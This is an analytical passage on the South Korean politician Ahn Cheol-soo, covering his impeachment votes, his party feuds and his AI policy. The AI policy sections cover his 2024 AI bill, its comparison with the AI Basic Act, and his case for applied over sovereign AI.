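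Impeaching a president takes two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. The opposition had 192, so the motion needed eight votes from the PPP. When it came up on 7 December, every PPP lawmaker except Ahn walked out of the chamber. Kim Ye-ji and Kim Sang-wook later came back. Ahn and Kim Ye-ji voted for impeachment, while Kim Sang-wook said he had voted against it. Only 195 members took part, so the motion failed.

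The Assembly tried again a week later. This time the PPP's members stayed to vote, and the motion passed by 204 to 85. Ahn supported it again, and at least a dozen members of his party must have done the same. His vote didn't change the result on either day, but the first was harder to cast because nobody else in his party was willing to stay in the room.

Ahn gave a constitutional reason for his vote, saying it was "beyond imagination" that a president with a duty to uphold the constitution would stage an unconstitutional coup. By his own account, his party criticised him for it. Breaking ranks was a poor way to win over the party members who had rejected him in 2023 and whose votes he would soon want again, though he had clashed with Yoon before and may also have had a personal motive.

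### The 2025 primary and the reform committee

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Four days later, in Gwanghwamun Square in central Seoul, Ahn declared his candidacy for the early presidential election. He argued that no one who had opposed the impeachment could win, and that he alone in the party could beat Lee Jae-myung. "You need to open your hearts," he told PPP members who dreaded a Lee presidency.

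His main promise was to amend the constitution. He wanted a referendum in 2026 on reducing the powers of both the president and the Assembly and shortening the presidential term from five years to four or three. His ten major pledges also included pension reform, more housing welfare and a stronger alliance with the United States. On 18 April he urged Yoon to leave the party to show that the party took responsibility for martial law.

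That was probably sound advice for a general election, but Ahn first had to win a primary in which many party members still sympathised with Yoon. He reached the final four and was eliminated on 29 April. Kim Moon-soo, who had opposed the impeachment, became the nominee and lost to Lee in June.

The defeated party then asked Ahn to lead its reform committee. He took the job on 2 July and resigned on 7 July, before the committee had started work. He said the leadership had refused his demand to hold two people to account for the party's failures, and announced at the same time that he would run for leader. His opponents could say that he had used the post to launch his leadership campaign, though a reform committee without power over personnel would have achieved little.

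Ahn did not reach the August run-off, in which Jang Dong-hyuk, another opponent of the impeachment, narrowly beat Kim Moon-soo. Ahn had now lost three internal party contests in under three years.

### From critic to ally of Jang Dong-hyuk

Jang came under pressure to resign after the PPP lost the local elections of 3 June 2026. That month, Ahn proposed postponing the question of Jang's future until August, according to 서울신문's *안철수 "장동혁, 국조 종료 전 쇄신안 내놔야"…8월로 거취 논의 유예 제안* (2026), and wanted a recovery plan that took account of the party's defeated candidates around Seoul. Ahn wrote that Jang should step down without regret if he was not up to producing one, according to iNews24's *안철수 "장 대표, 명징한 대안을⋯힘에 부치면 '결자해지'"* (2026).

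By August Ahn had become one of Jang's most useful supporters because of his quarrel with Han Dong-hoon, who had led the PPP at the time of martial law and had gone further than Ahn in the 2025 primary. The party expelled Han in January 2026 over a scandal about its online message board. In November 2024 a computer fault had let users search the board by members' full names, and they found many posts attacking Yoon and his wife under the names of Han and his relatives. The party's auditors later counted 1,428 posts from five of the family's accounts. Han says he never joined the board or wrote anything on it. In June Han won his first seat in the Assembly, as an independent in a Busan by-election, and he wanted to rejoin the party.

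On 12 July Ahn formally opposed Han's return to the PPP and told him not to come anywhere near the party. Ahn said he had kept an open mind until he testified at the trial of Choo Kyung-ho, the mayor of Daegu. Segye Ilbo's *안철수 “한동훈 복당 단호히 반대… 우리당 얼씬도 말라”* (2026) reports that Choo is charged with playing an important part in insurrection. Choo was the PPP's floor leader on the night of martial law, and the court has to establish why many of the party's lawmakers gathered at its headquarters instead of in the Assembly, where they could have voted.

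Ahn testified that Han was the first to send lawmakers to the headquarters. He based this partly on what lawmakers who had been there told him, and said official party records confirmed it. Han publicly disputed this. At a press conference covered by iNews24, Ahn complained that Han had accused him of distortion while ignoring several summonses to testify. He accepted that Han had helped to stop martial law but asked why the night had to become one man's "hero narrative".

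A month later he wanted Jang to bar Han's allies in the party, whom he called "readmission activists", from standing for the PPP in the next general election. He also called for the expulsion of three lawmakers already facing disciplinary proceedings. "Rotten wounds must be cut out," he said. iNews24 noted that he had also appeared at an outdoor rally in Seoul's Olympic Park. Jang had been going to the park to join protesters who alleged election fraud, but Ahn's presence at a rally does not mean he shared the allegation.

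He sounded milder in the autumn. On 2 November he said conservatives needed to unite to win the next general election, but that arguing about one person's return would only divide them. "The order is wrong," he said, according to Pressian's *안철수, '훈훈연대'에 "친한파가 만들어낸 말…오 시장은 전혀 생각없어"* (2026).

The mildness lasted about ten days. On 11 November Hwang Kyung-sung, a member of the ethics committee that had expelled Han, alleged that outsiders had decided whom to punish and how severely, and that the committee had rubber-stamped their decisions. He accused Jang of interfering, which Jang denies. Calls for Han's return followed at once. Ahn wrote the next day that the "river of readmission" had flooded again and that Han's side wanted to drown every conservative in it. He wrote that they should build a new house instead of shaking the old one and demanding to be let in.

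Han announced on 29 November that he would sue to annul his expulsion. Ahn replied that Han should first find and prosecute whoever had stolen his family's names, according to WikiTree's *안철수가 오늘 한동훈에게 쏘아붙이면서 던진 말* (2026). He cited his own experience as a target of the "Druking" affair, in which a group used software to inflate the approval counts on online news comments around the 2017 presidential election. He had supported a special prosecutor, whose investigation sent a former governor, Kim Kyoung-soo, to prison.

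The argument is clever, but it does not answer Hwang's allegation, since the party could have rigged the procedure whoever wrote the posts. Ahn's demand is still awkward for Han, who had said in February that relatives defending him had posted links to editorials criticising the Yoons. At least some of the posts may therefore not involve identity theft. iNews24 reported that Han filed his suit at the Seoul Southern District Court on 2 December and asked the court to suspend the expulsion in the meantime.

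### Emergency medicine

In November 2026, after investigators searched the children's emergency centre at Ajou University Hospital, Ahn, a physician by training, said that if he were president he would have met the staff in person and apologised. According to 서울신문, he argued that compulsory investigations in essential medicine could make doctors more reluctant to treat patients.

He proposed strengthening the "Good Samaritan" law, which protects people who give emergency care in good faith, to reduce emergency staff's legal liability. He also proposed a separate law to protect emergency rooms. The argument for both is that a doctor who fears prosecution may turn away the riskiest patients, who most need treatment. But wider immunity could make it harder for families to find out whether a death was avoidable. Much would depend on whether gross negligence stayed punishable.

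### Ambitions and the charge of inconsistency

Segye Ilbo wrote on 1 December that Ahn, once known for centrism and pragmatism, was using rough language inside and outside his party. That day he called Hong Ihk-pyo, the nominee for unification minister, a consistent "North Korea lover" and told him to withdraw. A month earlier, Ahn had told the newspaper in an interview that President Lee lacked the qualities of a democratic citizen.

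Han's allies think Ahn has simply changed sides again. Kim Jong-hyuk, a former member of the PPP's leadership, listed Ahn's endorsements and parties from Park Won-soon onwards and asked since when he had loved the PPP so much. Kim responded to Ahn's suggestion that Han start a party by saying Ahn was the expert in that, Pressian reported. The lawmaker Park Jeong-ha feared that people around Jang were using Ahn as a "host". Woo Jae-jun, a member of the party's leadership outside Jang's camp, asked whether Ahn now regretted voting for impeachment.

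Ahn answers that Han's conduct changed his mind, and that the party and its members are the victims of the message-board affair. This is a fairly good reply to Woo, since one can think both that Yoon deserved impeachment and that Han would be a disruptive colleague, and Ahn has not taken back his vote. He could also distinguish his own dissent from that of Han's allies, some of whom had campaigned for an independent against the PPP's candidate. In July he said this needed sorting out.

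It explains his support for Jang less well. Ahn had suggested in June that Jang consider resigning, and Han's reaction to some court testimony was no reason to think better of Jang. Ahn, who had sat alone in the chamber in 2024, was also now asking the leadership to purge the party of dissenters.

Ambition would explain both. Segye Ilbo reported that Ahn was considering a run at the next party convention, and attacking Han could win over the members who had rejected him in 2023 and 2025. iNews24 reported another theory, that he wanted Jang's help to win the party's nomination for mayor of Seoul. Oh, who was mayor again, was awaiting a final ruling in a political funding case, and a by-election could follow as early as April 2027 if he lost his office. Pressian quoted the lawmaker Han Ji-a, who found it odd that such an experienced politician would exclude people when the party had to join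 forces to win in 2028.

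## Technology policy and the AI Basic Act, 2017–2026

### Campaign pledges

Ahn's most distinctive technology pledge in the 2017 presidential campaign was to restructure schooling. South Korean children spend six years in primary school, three in middle school and three in high school. He proposed five years of primary school, five of secondary school and two of career exploration or vocational training, with children starting a year earlier. They could then finish their general education before preparing for university entrance, which dominates Korean high schools. He thought they would need this as AI and automation changed the economy. He also promised to abolish the Ministry of Education and give long-term planning to a national committee. In industry, he wanted private companies to lead and the government to support them.

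His 2022 programme was closer to traditional industrial policy. Under the slogan "5-5-5", he promised a clear world lead in five technologies, which would produce five companies the size of Samsung Electronics and make South Korea one of the world's five leading economies. This was an ambitious goal for one presidential term, since Samsung was by far the country's largest company.

In early 2025 Ahn chaired a PPP special committee on AI, and in that spring's primary he promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. President Lee Jae-myung's government has the same goal in its AI action plan for 2026–2028, so Ahn disagrees with the government mostly about how to reach it.

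### The 2024 AI bill

Ahn filed a bill "on fostering the AI industry and securing trust" at the start of the National Assembly's new term in 2024. By October lawmakers had filed eleven AI bills, and his had the lowest bill number. Four civil-society groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, compared them all in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024).

As its title suggests, the bill had two purposes, and the other bills shared the industrial one. The law firm Lee & Ko found in *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024) that the bills contained largely the same support measures: research funding, technical standards, training data, and help for start-ups and companies adopting AI. The bills also shared a core definition of AI: the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. The four groups objected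 that this would cover old-fashioned translation software.

Ahn divided the companies he wanted to regulate into those that develop AI and those that use it to provide a product or service, a distinction only two other sponsors made. This matters because the developer of a diagnostic system knows how it was trained, while the hospital using it sees what happens to patients. Even so, the groups thought it was unclear whether such a hospital counted as a business or only as a user.

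He dealt with risk by listing fields of use. AI counted as "high-risk area" AI if it served, for example, energy and water supply, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, credit scoring or public bodies' decisions about citizens. Companies in these fields would have to:

- run a risk management plan and keep documents showing what they had done,
- explain the system's results, main criteria and training data as far as technically possible,
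- protect users and keep the system under human supervision.

Makers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would have to tell users about it and label the output.

Parts of Ahn's bill went further than most of the rival bills. It classed the processing of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, as high-risk in general, while most sponsors limited this to criminal investigations and arrests. Ahn was also one of only three sponsors to include non-discrimination and transparency in the basic principles. But his bill banned no uses of AI outright, gave people affected by an AI decision no right to challenge it, and set no penalty for companies that neglected their high-risk duties. Most of the other bills had the same gaps. The groups doubted that such duties would have any effect. Their doubt seems justified, since a company that ignored the duties would have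 risked little more than bad publicity.

### From nineteen bills to one law

The Assembly's science and broadcasting committee merged 19 bills into one, the AI Basic Act, in November 2024. Five came from the PPP, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides, according to the law firm Shin & Kim in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The full Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

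| | Ahn's bill | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Developers and service providers defined separately | Same division |
| Risky uses | "High-risk area" AI, by list of fields | "High-impact" AI, by a similar list plus school assessment |
| Biometric data | Processing in general | Criminal investigation and arrest |
| Banned uses | None | None |
| Generative AI | Notice and labels | Notice and labels |
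| Very large models | No separate duty | Risk assessment and monitoring, with results sent to the science minister |
| Enforcement of high-risk duties | No penalty | Investigation and corrective orders, with fines for disobeying them |
| Safety institute | Yes | Yes |

The resemblance is close, but most of the bills resembled one another, so it is weak evidence of Ahn's own influence. Features that few other sponsors proposed are better evidence. Besides the division between developers and service providers, these include the AI Safety Institute, which only Ahn and his party colleague Jeong Jeom-sig proposed. But the science ministry already planned to open one that November, so the idea probably did not come from either of them. The Act also provides for an industry promotion association with the same Korean name as in Ahn's bill, while two other sponsors had used a slightly different name.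 The four groups had feared that this association would become a business lobby.

Some of the Act's stricter provisions came from elsewhere. The duties for very large models follow Jeong's bill, which applied them to generative AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The ministry's power to investigate companies appeared only in the merged text. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that PPP lawmaker Park Jun-tae objected to it for that reason.

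Enforcement is still mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won. It applies to companies that fail to tell users about AI in advance, foreign companies that do not appoint a required local agent, and anyone who disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. The European Union can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for using a banned kind of AI, which would be 70 billion won for a company with sales of 1 trillion won.

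Ahn says he was the first to sponsor a comprehensive AI bill in the previous Assembly, which sat from 2020 to 2024. This is doubtful, because the OECD's entry on the law, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the first version to July 2020, almost two years before Ahn won his seat in Bundang-gap. Yang Hyang-ja, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed a bill that September that combined industry support with a duty to protect human rights, as Yoon reported in *Assemblywoman Yang Hyang-ja Proposes the "Act on Fostering the Artificial Intelligence Industry"*. Ahn's claim could hold only under a narrow definition of "comprehensive". The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* describes another lawmaker, the Democratic Party's Jo Incheol, as having laid the foundation for the Act with his own bill.

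Ahn also regrets that South Korea did not pass its law before the European Union, and blames party disputes over broadcasting, which the same committee handles. An earlier merged bill had won a vote in the committee in February 2023, more than a year before the European law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*. The bill expired when that Assembly's term ended in May 2024. But civil-society groups had also fought a clause that let companies release AI first and face regulation later, so broadcasting was probably not the only obstacle.

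### Applied AI or sovereign AI

Ahn set out his current views in an interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026), held on 28 July and published in August. He criticised the government's emphasis on sovereign AI, meaning models that a country builds and controls itself to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. He argued that South Korea cannot realistically compete with the United States and China in general-purpose models because they have so much more talent and capital. In his view, the country should keep the core technology and knowledge but not "concentrate all national resources" on building its own models.

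Ahn would use foreign and open-source models to make products in fields where South Korea is already strong, such as manufacturing, health care and physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. He also wants to digitise Korean historical and cultural material and train AI on it. The translation of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the court records of Korea's last royal house, led to successes such as the film *The King and the Clown* and the television drama *Dae Jang Geum*. He therefore sees funding for the humanities as an investment in technology as well.

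His main precedent is the personal computer. Koreans did not develop DOS or Windows, he said, but they built the Hangul word processor, the web portals Naver and Daum and his own V3 on top of them. This shows how much a country can earn on somebody else's platform, but it supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. A copy of DOS kept working whatever its maker did next, while a company that reaches a foreign model over the internet can lose access or face a higher price overnight. Users can avoid this problem by running open-source models on their own machines, but nobody has to release the next one. V3 was also itself a domestic alternative to foreign antivirus programs, and by AhnLab's account, Ahn turned down McAfee partly to keep it that way.

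The government draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. It made its case more explicitly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, so that safety measures could catch up. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, replied that South Korea had no room to slow down, iNews24 reported in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'* (2026). He argued that countries without frontier AI could fall behind in industry, the economy and security, and that slowing down is very different for a leader than for a country still catching up. He also wanted safeguards to develop faster, and promised to prepare a frontier model project alongside the existing one for Korean foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build applications.

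South Korean developers also worry about dependence. At a seminar held by the presidential AI strategy committee on 1 October, Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the AI company Upstage, warned that slowing down at home would make the gap permanent. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chairman, called safe frontier capability a necessity, according to *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위* (서, 2026).

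The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Securing AI models is only one of the action plan's twelve strategic areas, and others include AI in industry and in culture, both of which Ahn favours. Bae wants models that connect sight and language to action, which physical AI needs. Ahn accepts that the country must keep core capabilities. They disagree mainly over how much money to put into models that may never match the American and Chinese ones, and Ahn gave no figure. His case is strongest if good open-source models stay available, while the government's is strongest if foreign suppliers restrict access, because the country could not quickly build up the expertise to develop a replacement.

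Ahn did not discuss loss of human control over AI or a slowdown in the interview, which took place before the September debate.

### Regulation and yearly revision

Ahn wants AI regulation to lean towards promotion. He accepts rules against "fundamental risks" but thinks a latecomer cannot compete under rules as strict as the leading countries'. The Act he helped bring about is already light on companies, with no banned uses and small fines. Businesses have instead complained that they cannot tell when their AI counts as high-impact, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), published after the law's first six months.

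He also wants the Assembly to review and revise the Act at least once a year. He said that the rankings of technologies and companies can change within six months, and that lawmakers should remove unnecessary rules before they hold anyone back. The case for a yearly review is fairly strong, because the Act leaves many details to decrees and guidelines whose effects nobody could know in advance. A yearly revision is harder to justify, because companies that already struggle to interpret the rules would have to prepare for different ones every year.

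The Assembly has been quick to amend the law. The government promulgated an amended version on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. More changes came into force on 21 July, including a requirement that public agencies consider AI products first. Between 22 June and 3 August, lawmakers proposed nine more amendments, as iNews24 reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may do.

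Ahn filed one of the nine on 26 July. He wants to split the duty to label AI-generated content the way he divided companies in 2024. If one company makes an image generator and another offers it in an app, the developer would have to embed a machine-readable mark in each picture, and the app's operator would have to add a label people can recognise. Neither could then leave the job to the other. Having two marks would also provide some backup, since a screenshot can remove the hidden one and cropping can remove the visible one, although someone determined could do both.

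Many amendments are waiting, and the committee may be the main cause of delay. Ahn wants to split it so that science and technology have their own committee, separate from broadcasting and communications, even if the total budget and staff stay the same. Broadcasting disputes would then no longer hold up science bills, though parties could still delay them to gain leverage in negotiations. He would also like more scientists and entrepreneurs in the Assembly.

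Ahn also proposed replacing the presidential office's senior secretary for AI with a chief for all of science and technology, who would oversee secretaries for AI, quantum computing and small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear power plant. He expects AI, quantum computing and energy to change society most over the next five to ten years, and argued that they depend on one another because data centres need a great deal of electricity and quantum computing could change how AI develops. To keep talent in the country, he wants looser rules so that professors can work as company executives or start businesses while they teach. He welcomed what he had heard was the first case of a Seoul National University professor also serving as an executive at Samsung Electronics.
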